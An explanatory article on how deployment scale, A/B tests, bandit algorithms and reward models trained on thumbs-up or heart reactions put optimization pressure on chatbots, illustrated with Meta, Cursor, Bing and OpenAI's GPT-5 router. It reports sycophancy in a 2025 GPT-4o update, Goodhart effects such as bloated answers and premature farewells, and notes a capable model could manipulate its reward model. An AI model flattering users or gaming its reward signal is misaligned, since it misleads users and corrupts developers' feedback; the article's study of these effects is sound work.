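# How deployment scale turns into optimization pressure on AI behavior

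## What optimization pressure from users means

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants keep changing them after release, partly in response to their users. A user might press thumbs-up under an answer, rewrite a bad one, or close the window and never come back. The developer records some of these reactions and uses them to choose between versions of the system or to train the next one, and the behavior that scored well becomes more common. Over many rounds, a system can move a long way toward what its users reward. Often that is also what helps them, but people reward flattery too. Whether a bigger audience makes this movement stronger or more harmful depends on how the developer turns feedback into changes.

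### From use to changed behavior

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Once staff think a new version is good enough, they run an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. User feedback can therefore influence an update both as a reward signal in training and as evidence when staff decide whether to launch. It did both in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

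Users leave most responses unrated. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart emoji. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counts about 200 rated turns, or 0.6%, in Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The people who rate may differ from those who don't.

A side-by-side choice gives cleaner feedback. The user picks between two responses to the same prompt, so a hard question or a bad mood counts equally against both. But because asking for feedback interrupts people, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses chat logs instead.

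Logs record what users do for their own reasons, and developers can treat this implicit behavior as a judgment of the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of Meta's signals was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tracks whether the code its model wrote stays in the project and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. Such signals cover far more conversations than explicit ratings do. In Cider Chat, the mood of follow-up messages provided a signal for about 67% of conversations, compared with 2% for the thumbs buttons.

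User behavior is hard to interpret. When Liu and colleagues used the content of people's follow-up messages to improve a model, it did better on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Nie and colleagues found user behavior noisy even after heavy filtering, so they based their main reward on trained annotators' judgments and used user behavior as a secondary signal.

A feedback signal is something a user does that the developer records and uses to judge a response, such as giving a thumbs-up, choosing between two responses side by side, or keeping an edit. The developer would want to improve user benefit itself, but usually can't measure it directly, so it uses feedback signals instead.

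### Putting a number on the pressure

Optimization pressure is how far selection moves a system's behavior toward whatever scores well on the feedback signal. To measure the movement, researchers treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training changes those probabilities. The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) of the new policy π from the starting policy π₀:

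D(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The divergence uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats, and it is zero if the policy has not changed. If a chatbot gave a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time before training, and gives each half the time afterward, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

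Training also requires a score for each response. Users can't rate every candidate a training run produces, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict from past feedback how well users will receive a response. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million responses, each labeled by whether it had received a heart.

The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-n: draw n responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The standard formula for the resulting divergence is

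log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 4, the value Han and colleagues used in training, this comes to 0.64 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9. Sampling 250 times as many responses produces only about nine times the divergence, which makes best-of-n a rather gentle method. In a 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 nats before real quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach that.

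*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the true divergence never exceeds the formula's value, and that the two nearly agree when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the n. The paper shows that they can differ, using a model with only two responses, both equally likely. Best-of-n can at most make this model give the better response every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

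KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, whereas optimization pressure is how far it has moved in a particular direction. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the feedback signal and still show a large divergence, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal and add very few nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make both points in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods, though it works well for comparisons within one method.

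Some researchers use "optimization pressure" for a setting the developer controls, and KL divergence measures how far the policy moves as a result. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it as e^(−α), where α is the strength of a term that keeps the policy close to random. The pressure approaches its maximum of 1 as α approaches zero. Han and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for the weight their training put on predicted hearts relative to helpfulness and safety. A higher setting generally moves the policy further, so using the phrase for the setting rarely conflicts with using it for the movement.

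### Data, incentives and capability

The experiment by Han and colleagues also shows that pressure is different from the volume of data. They trained three versions of a model with the same feedback and the same reward models, but set the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Compared with the first version, the second received 9.7% more hearts from real users and the third received 28% more. More data can make a given amount of pressure safer, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons held up better under optimization.

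A company's commercial interest in pleasing its users explains why it might use their feedback, but the interest alone doesn't change how likely a model is to respond in any particular way. Apple presumably wants satisfied customers as much as any company does, yet when it introduced the third generation of its foundation models in 2026, it wrote that it does not train them on user interactions. That statement covers only training. If Apple chose between versions by looking at usage, or changed a model because people had stopped using it, usage would be a feedback signal and would exert some pressure.

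Optimization pressure is also distinct from capability, and a more capable model does not always exploit the flaws in a reward model faster. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that real quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization, but it did not over-optimize more. The comparison covers only two sizes, both far below today's models, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

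### Goodhart's law

Selection can break the link between the feedback signal and the benefit it is meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization, and describes four variants.

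The regressional variant comes from noise. A high score usually reflects some real quality and some luck, so picking the top scorer selects for both and makes the gain look larger than it is. For example, a team might try twenty versions of a chatbot, ship the one with the most thumbs-ups, and see part of its lead vanish the following month. Gao and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, real quality still rises whenever the score does.

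Extremal effects appear when selection pushes behavior outside the range in which the measure worked. For example, if users prefer a chatbot's three-paragraph answers to its one-line answers, training can push it to write thirty paragraphs, which nobody wants to read. Gao and colleagues encountered overlong answers in other experiments. They think extremal effects are mainly responsible for overoptimization, the stage at which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to predict because behavior changes sharply at a point nobody has yet observed.

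In the causal variant, the signal and the benefit are correlated, but the developer raises the signal without affecting what made them correlate. For example, satisfied people tend to have long conversations with a chatbot, so the developer trains it to end every reply with a question. Conversations get longer, but users are no more satisfied than before.

The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. For example, sellers of a diet pill might agree to upvote every chatbot reply that recommends it. A sufficiently capable model could also be that party, by manipulating its own reward model, though Gao and colleagues judged the models they used in 2022 too weak to do this.

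Strongly optimizing a flawed measure does not always harm the goal it stands for. Karwowski and colleagues ran thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids with a goal square, and optimized a flawed reward in each. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They drew their rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate for chatbots.

### Where the number of users comes in

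If a developer never uses its users' ratings or behavior to train a model or choose between versions, their feedback puts no optimization pressure on the model's policy, even if the product has a billion users.

Suppose a developer pays a hundred people to compare responses and then tunes a model hard against the result. If each rater judges a thousand pairs, that makes 100,000 comparisons, as many as Gao and colleagues generated for their experiments. Their labels came from a large reward model standing in for humans, with no users involved, yet the optimization still went far enough for real quality to peak and decline. The hundred-rater model is under heavy optimization pressure, while the billion-user product is under none from its users. Users create this pressure only when what they do changes which behavior survives.

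Where such a loop exists, scale can change how many versions the developer tries, how accurately it measures each one, how far each update moves the policy, and how many rounds it runs. Meta's AI characters illustrate all four.

Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. In A/B tests, they typically gave each version 10% of the traffic. A team with ten times the users could give each version 1%, measure it just as well, and test ten times as many at once. This adds only modest pressure, though. If the versions are treated as random draws from what the team might have built, the best-of-n formula applies to them too, and picking the best of twenty amounts to at most about 2 nats, measured over versions instead of responses.

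A test's accuracy depends on how many people each arm reaches. Meta's tests before launch were so small that some of the measured improvements were compatible with no improvement. The week-long tests on public traffic showed statistically significant gains for most versions. If a developer can't tell which improvements are real, it will often select versions that only did well by chance.

The developer sets how far an update moves the policy, through n, the weight on each reward or a penalty on KL divergence. Users influence this only indirectly. More feedback can make a reward model reliable over a wider range, which can make a larger update look safe. Meta moved the policy too far with its twelfth version. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred that version's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In the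 live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta has since treated 65% as the limit.

The number of rounds depends partly on how quickly a product collects enough new feedback. Meta deployed its eight post-launch versions over about nine months, while Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of Cursor's model every five hours. Each of their rounds starts from billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) of user interactions with the current version, and they report needing batches that large because the signal is noisy. A product with a few thousand users could not collect that much in five hours.

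## A/B tests and bandit algorithms on live users

A developer can test which of two chatbot versions people prefer by giving each version to some of its users. In an A/B test, it does this for a fixed period, compares the results and then decides what to launch. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports that larger companies start testing more than 100 new variants every business day. A bandit algorithm, the main alternative, keeps adjusting each version's share of the traffic as results come in. With either method, having more users lets a developer choose between versions based on smaller differences.

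### The steps of an A/B test

Staff first pick a metric, such as the share of messages that receive a heart, and decide how many people the test will include and how long it will run. Software then randomly assigns each user to the current version (the control) or the new one (the treatment), and users get the same version when they return. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be otherwise alike, and they use the product during the same days, with the same news and outages. When the test ends, an analyst calculates the metric for each group and checks whether the difference is bigger than chance would usually produce. If the new version is clearly ahead, the company normally launches it.

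*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) draws lessons from thousands of tests at Microsoft, many of them on its search engine, Bing. It recommends continuously running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version, so any difference comes from chance or a fault in the testing system. In one A/A test, the measured difference began well below zero and climbed for four days, a pattern that a hopeful designer could easily have mistaken for users getting used to a new feature. Early results swing a lot because few users have contributed to them. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of lying outside the range that will cover 95% of results after three weeks.

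Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric their designers wanted to improve. Seven of the eight models that Nie and colleagues tested on Meta's public users raised engagement, but the team had screened candidates before exposing users to them.

### How small a difference a test can find

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size detects with a chosen power, usually 80%.

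Suppose users leave a reaction on a share p of messages. Score a message 1 if it gets a reaction and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one score is p(1 − p). Adding up n independent scores multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², so the average has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The test compares two such averages, one per arm, and the variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

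standard error = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

At the usual 5% significance level, the analyst treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Equally good versions will produce a gap that large 5% of the time. Now suppose the new version truly is better, by exactly 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference will land above the threshold half the time and below it half the time, so the power is only 50%. To bring it up to 80%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That makes 2.80 in total:

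minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The smallest effect an A/B test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size n. Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many messages, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

For a reaction that users leave on 0.1% of messages, the rate that Han and colleagues reported for hearts, the formula gives:

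| Messages per arm | Expected reactions per arm | Smallest relative change the test will reliably find |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | about 125% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1.25% |

With ten reactions per arm the normal approximation is crude, so the 125% is only a rough guide, but a test of that size is clearly useless for detecting improvements smaller than a doubling. Even a million messages per arm leaves considerable uncertainty. The test by Han and colleagues had that many, and the 95% confidence interval for its 9.7% increase in hearts ran from about 0.7% to 19%. If the true improvement is 9.7%, a repeat of the test would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

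Even that interval may be too narrow, because it treats every message as independent even though the test randomized users. If a few users leave hearts on everything, a million messages contain less information than one message from each of a million users.

When a reaction is rare, the smallest relative change a test can detect depends almost entirely on the number of reactions. A developer with a small audience can therefore compensate by measuring a more common signal. If half of all messages trigger some measurable behavior, such as the user continuing the conversation, 10,000 messages per arm are enough to detect a relative change of about 4%. This is a smaller change than a million messages can detect for hearts, although the signal is different and possibly worse.

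Running the test for longer also collects more data, but this doesn't help with every metric. Kohavi and colleagues found that it did little for sessions per user, the number of separate visits each person makes. Over a month the average number of sessions rises, but the differences between light and heavy users grow even faster, which cancels the benefit of the extra data. The only remedy they suggest is to put more users per day into each arm, so a company with a small audience can't make up for its lack of users by running the test longer.

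Even the largest companies run short of users for their experiments. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, point out that developers of mature products look for improvements of a fraction of a percent, and they quote an earlier paper's remark that Google was unsatisfied with its traffic at 10 billion searches a month. As a product grows, its developer can test for smaller effects, and tends to do so until it is short of data again.

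### Picking the best of several versions

Companies often test more than two versions. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Microsoft test of six designs for a box on a real estate site, in which the winning design raised revenue per user by almost 10%. The gain a company should expect from such a test depends on how much the versions really differ, how many there are, and how accurately the test measures them.

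Suppose each version has a true effect on the metric, and that these effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The test adds noise with standard deviation e, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of k measured scores will on average lie m(k) × √(s² + e²) above the mean, where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand. Only part of the winner's lead is real. On average that part is s²/(s² + e²), the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. Multiplying the two expressions gives

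expected gain = s × m(k) × s/√(s² + e²)

The last factor is the accuracy of the measurement, defined as the correlation between measured and true effects. It ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect test. The gain is relative to launching one of the versions at random, so if the versions are worse on average than the one already in use, the winner may also be worse than it.

If a team tests ten versions with a true spread of 1% and noise of 4% per version, the accuracy is 1/√17, or 0.24, and the expected gain is 0.37%. For a reaction on 0.1% of messages, 4% noise corresponds to about 625,000 messages per version. With a hundred times as many users, the noise falls to 0.4%, the accuracy rises to 0.93, and the expected gain becomes 1.43%. The larger audience nearly quadruples how far the choice moves the product toward whatever the metric rewards, so the optimization pressure rises even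 though the team has built the same ten versions.

There is a ceiling, however. Even a perfect test of these ten versions would gain only 1.54%, so a further increase in users would be almost worthless unless the team also built more versions. It could have spent the extra users that way from the start:

| Audience | Versions | Noise per version | Accuracy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4% | 0.24 | 0.37% |
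| 100 times larger | 10 | 0.4% | 0.93 | 1.43% |
| 100 times larger | 40 | 0.8% | 0.78 | 1.69% |
| 100 times larger | 100 | 1.3% | 0.62 | 1.56% |
| 100 times larger | 1,000 | 4% | 0.24 | 0.79% |

The best plan tests about 40 versions, with each one reaching 25 times as many people as before. Using all the extra people to test more versions would waste most of the advantage, because the expected value of the best version grows very slowly as versions are added. The calculation also assumes that creating a version takes no resources. That is nearly true of a new system prompt or a changed default setting, but Han and colleagues needed 256 high-end processors for one to two days to train each version of their model.

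### The winner's curse and rare large effects

In the example with the original audience, the winning version's measured lead averages 6.3%, but its real lead averages only 0.37%. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It is the regressional Goodhart effect in live experiments, and having more users reduces it. With the larger audience, the winner's measured lead averages 1.66% and its real lead averages 1.43%.

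A company can also correct for luck without more users, using a method described in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019). The company estimates from its past experiments how large true effects tend to be, then pulls each new result toward the typical effect. If effects are normally distributed, it shrinks all results by the same proportion. In the example, it would keep one seventeenth of each measured lead.

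But effects may not be normally distributed. Azevedo and colleagues cite evidence from Bing, Facebook and eBay that the distribution has fat tails, meaning that most changes do almost nothing and a few have very large effects. How much to shrink a result then depends on its size. A modest result, even a statistically significant one, probably comes from a typical change whose measured effect was inflated by chance, so the company should shrink it heavily. A huge result is more likely to come from one of the rare big successes and needs little correction.

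The usual significance threshold is a poor rule for deciding what to launch under these conditions. Given the distribution of true effects that Azevedo and colleagues fitted to Bing, the company should launch any change that beats the control by 0.47 standard errors if launching costs nothing. If launching costs the equivalent of a 0.01% loss in quality, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, because most changes have true effects too small to outweigh even that cost.

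Fat tails also change how a company should divide its users among tests. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) finds that the best strategy depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, unpredictable successes. If they come from typical ideas, the company should run a few large tests, because a small test is nearly useless when its result is too noisy to change a decision. If they come from rare successes, the company should test as many ideas as it can, because even a small test will reveal them. In the 2018 draft, which case applies depends on whether the distribution's third moment, the average of the cubed effect, is finite.

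The draft's data came from about 1,505 experiments at Bing, averaging about 20 million users each. The distribution of their results had such fat tails that even its variance appeared to be infinite. The marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the research as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing's tests were larger than necessary. Bing could have tested 20% more ideas just by no longer filtering out the less promising ones beforehand. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) restates the rule that, when the tails are fat enough, users should be split equally across all the available ideas, even though each test will then have little statistical power.

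This casts doubt on the earlier advice about 40 versions. The best of a thousand ideas is about twice as good as the best of ten under a normal distribution, but typically about thirty times as good under a distribution with tails as fat as Bing's. With tails that fat, a developer with a huge audience would do better to try a great many ideas.

It's unclear how far this applies to chatbots. None of the evidence comes from them. Also, in the model, a company can launch every idea that works, whereas a chatbot usually has one default AI model at a time. Prompts, interface features and response settings fit this assumption better because a developer can combine them.

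### A precise result on the wrong metric

Fat tails make very large results believable, but a real result can still be misleading. A bug in a Bing experiment caused some users to see very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft's executives judged Bing's progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, so by those measures the bug looked like a large improvement.

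Kohavi and colleagues explain what happened. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and next to such bad results the ads looked comparatively useful, so people clicked on more of them. In the long run those people would have moved to a competitor, but a short experiment doesn't capture that. To find a better metric, the team broke the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

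The number of users can't help judge an experiment, because the experiment's design fixes it for each arm. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back. Queries per session should generally go down, as long as people still finish what they came to do, though a drop can also mean they gave up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of the metric it used to judge experiments.

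A larger test of the bug would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the same misleading increase. Larger tests also don't correct faults in how a company records behavior. In another Bing experiment, recorded clicks rose after added code slowed the page slightly, though users weren't necessarily clicking more. Some browsers discard the record of a click if the next page starts loading too soon, and the delay gave more of these records time to get through.

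A 30% jump in revenue is noticeable even in a small sample, and large enough that people will question it. Smaller errors of the same kind are harder to catch. Suppose a change makes a chatbot's answers slightly vaguer, so people have to ask more follow-up questions and send 0.5% more messages. In a small test, this increase would be indistinguishable from noise, and the developer would be about as likely to reject the change as to keep it. In a test with enough users, it would appear as a statistically significant improvement. With accurate measurement, developers can therefore end up selecting changes that exploit small flaws in a metric as reliably as changes that slightly improve the product.

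On the other hand, a large audience makes better metrics practical. One example is sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues couldn't measure more precisely by running tests for longer. A developer with few users may have to settle for clicks or message counts, while one with many can measure whether people come back, if it chooses to.

### Bandit algorithms

While an A/B test runs, half the participants get the worse version, even if the answer is obvious after two days. Bandit algorithms try to reduce the number of people who get the worse version. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to split their coins between trying out machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. Azevedo and colleagues trace the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, which was inspired by clinical trials.

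Thompson's method, now known as Thompson sampling, needs only a count of successes and failures for each arm. Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot, A and B, and asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each response. For each version, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its true thumbs-up rate. At first, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After u thumbs-up and d thumbs-down, the distribution is a beta distribution with parameters u + 1 and d + 1, which peaks at the observed rate and narrows as the counts grow. When a message arrives, the algorithm draws a random rate from each version's distribution, uses the version with the higher draw, and adds the user's reaction to that version's counts.

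At the start, each version gets half the messages. If A's first response earns a thumbs-up and B's a thumbs-down, A already has a 5/6 (83%) chance of winning the next draw. Suppose the results later reverse, and after 100 responses each, A has 30 thumbs-up and B has 40. B now wins about 93% of the draws. An ordinary significance test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.14, which an analyst would call inconclusive. The algorithm sends most of the traffic to B anyway, but occasionally tries A in case the early numbers were a fluke.

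The standard way to judge a bandit algorithm is its regret, the number of successes it loses by not using the best arm from the beginning. With two arms,

expected regret = difference in success rates × expected number of messages sent to the worse arm

If the true rates are 30% and 40%, a test that splits 100,000 messages equally has a regret of 0.1 × 50,000, or 5,000 thumbs-up. A bandit can do far better. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that any algorithm that does well across all possible success rates must, in the long run, send the worse arm at least about

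log T / D

messages out of a total of T. Here D is the KL divergence between one response's possible outcomes under the worse arm and under the better arm. Thompson sampling comes close to this limit when T is large. For rates of 30% and 40%, D is 0.0216 nats, so the worse version gets about 640 of the first million messages and about 960 of the first billion. A thousand times the traffic adds only half again as many messages to the worse version.

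This advantage takes far more traffic to appear when the signal is rare. If A earns a heart on 0.1% of messages and B on 0.11%, D is only about 0.0000047 nats. The formula then gives about 4.4 million messages to the worse version out of the first billion, less than half a percent. For a product with only a million messages in total, the formula gives a number larger than that total, and a bandit would still be splitting traffic fairly evenly when the messages ran out.

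A contextual bandit also uses information about the user or the request, such as the language, the time of day or whether the question involves code, to pick an arm. It estimates how well each arm does in each situation. If programmers like short answers and people who want company like warm ones, an A/B test that compares overall averages will give both groups whichever style scores higher, but a contextual bandit can learn to give each group the style it prefers.

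The number of users limits how finely a contextual bandit can distinguish between groups. In a test with 100 million messages per arm, a group that sends 1% of them contributes a million per arm, enough to detect a 12.5% difference in hearts. With a million messages per arm, the same group would contribute only 10,000, which would reveal almost nothing about its preferences. Many contextual bandits reduce this problem by sharing information between similar situations, at the risk of misjudging what an unusual group prefers.

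### Automatic selection and slow rewards

After an A/B test, someone has to decide whether to launch the winner, and can reject it after reading some of its responses or looking at other metrics. A bandit chooses a version each time a message arrives, and it can shift almost all the traffic to one version without anyone approving the change. If Han and colleagues had let a bandit maximize hearts, it would soon have favored the version that earned 28% more of them, regardless of its other flaws. Developers can limit this, for instance by giving every version a minimum share of the traffic or by stopping the algorithm when a safety measure falls, but they have to think of the relevant measure in advance.

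A bandit algorithm can only choose among the versions its developer supplies. With two versions, the most it can do is always use the one that scores better. Training a model on feedback isn't limited in this way, because it can produce behavior that none of the earlier versions had.

Bandit algorithms favor rewards that arrive quickly because they shift traffic quickly. Suppose version A gets thumbs-up on 40% of its responses and version B on 30%, but people who use B are more likely to come back the following week. At 1,000 messages an hour, Thompson sampling would probably be sending nearly everything to A within a day or two. Over the week, B would get roughly 560 of 168,000 messages, too few to show any difference in return visits. If the algorithm picks a version separately for each message, the same person will use both versions, and nobody can attribute their return to either.

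Kohavi and colleagues treat a week as the minimum length for a test, because behavior differs between weekdays and weekends. Some effects last far longer. After a bug gave some Bing users a very bad experience, the affected groups still hadn't fully recovered three months later. A bandit rewarded only for clicks on the day of the search would not have detected this. To account for lasting effects, a developer can assign each user to a single arm and use either a delayed reward or a prediction of it. Waiting for the delayed reward gives up much of the bandit's speed advantage. A prediction is available sooner, but it is another proxy, so the bandit can favor arms that raise the prediction without improving the actual outcome.

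### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router that worked somewhat like a contextual bandit. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, based on the type of conversation, the request's complexity, whether it required tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and how often answers were correct. In bandit terms, the request was the context, the models were the arms, and the signals supplied the reward. OpenAI didn't describe the algorithm, so it may not have been a bandit in the strict sense. One of the signals, correctness, also isn't a user reaction.

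Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance in GPT-5's first week and that many people blamed the router. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model.

The router changed which models people used. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These figures show the effect of introducing automatic routing. OpenAI has not published how much the router later changed in response to feedback.

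On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan. They got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* present this as a way to "maximize choice". The Decoder, citing WIRED, gives a different reason. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by user feedback, people on these plans preferred the standard chat experience.

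If the unnamed source is right, OpenAI relied on a measure of the whole product to overrule an algorithm that was learning from individual requests. The measure and the algorithm both depended on how users behaved, and neither directly tracked whether people were better off. Waiting several minutes for the answer to a simple question is frustrating, and some of the users who left may have been right to. But a person who gets a fast, wrong answer and never finds out will look satisfied in the data. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught people when a slow answer is worth the wait.

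The router also had a safety role for a time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025 OpenAI began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, saying that it now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. Training a router only on satisfaction and speed would not specifically have taught it to treat such conversations differently.

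Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI also continued to adjust the thinking time of its reasoning models. In January 2026 it shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking settings because it had found that users preferred faster responses, and in February it made another small cut based on testing. It described these changes as part of ongoing experiments to balance answer quality against speed. It had also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it in February.

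By mid-2026, OpenAI let people turn automatic switching on or off, and in August it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to set how much the model thinks before answering. By late October, paying users largely had the single model that the original announcement had promised, combining the fast and reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol covers every level from Instant to Extra High, and users pick the level. ChatGPT Business still has a setting that lets the system decide to think longer when a user has selected Instant.

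## Training on thumbs-up ratings and emoji reactions

Training a chatbot on users' ratings can produce new behavior, unlike choosing between finished versions, and each update can push the chatbot further toward whatever earned good ratings. The developer collects ratings, trains a reward model to predict them, combines that model's score with other rewards, and updates the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Han and colleagues followed all these steps using the heart emojis, or Love reactions, that users leave on messages from Meta's chatbot.

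### From hearts to a reward model

They chose hearts after comparing how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. After controlling for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, they found that a rate of hearts ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. But this compares different people, and cheerful users may both leave more hearts and come back more often. In that case, a chatbot that earned more hearts wouldn't necessarily retain more users.

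Users give hearts to only 0.1% of messages, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore rebalanced the data, using a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. A product with a hundredth of that traffic would have 1,000 hearts to train on.

Rebalancing inflates the predicted probabilities but leaves their order alone. To get from 0.1% to 10%, a developer can keep every message with a heart and a random one in 111 of the rest, which gives

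odds of a heart in the training data = 111 × odds in real use

A response with a true 0.1% chance of a heart then looks like it has a 10% chance, and one with a true 0.2% chance looks like it has an 18% chance, so the second still scores higher. Rebalancing doesn't correct for which users leave hearts or when.

The reward model was a language model with 8 billion parameters. It learned to predict whether a chatbot response had a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the response. When Han and colleagues tested it on later conversations, it scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users in A/B tests. Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly for hearts, so the correlation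 describes the reward model before anyone optimized against it.

The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the two responses in each comparison come from different conversations. A reward model can get many of these comparisons right by recognizing grateful users, without learning which of two replies to the same message is better. Training a chatbot requires a reward model that can compare replies to the same message, because the chatbot can change its reply but not the mood the user arrived in.

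Han and colleagues studied this problem with a public dataset of paired responses. They kept one response at random from each pair, labeled it by whether it had won, and trained a reward model on these unpaired examples. It picked the better response only about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But the random choice made every prompt equally likely to come with a good label or a bad one, so the experiment left out a difficulty of real use, where some prompts attract far more hearts than others.

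### Who rates, and when

Heart reactions are more common in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing. People often leave one at the end of a chat as a warm goodbye. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.

A user who reacts to a chatbot's farewell with a heart might be thanking it for an answer ten messages earlier, or just saying goodbye back. Either way, the heart is recorded as a label on the farewell, so the reward model learns to score farewells highly. If the chatbot then says goodbye halfway through a conversation, it repeats the words that received the heart without giving the help the user may have been thanking it for, which is a causal Goodhart effect.

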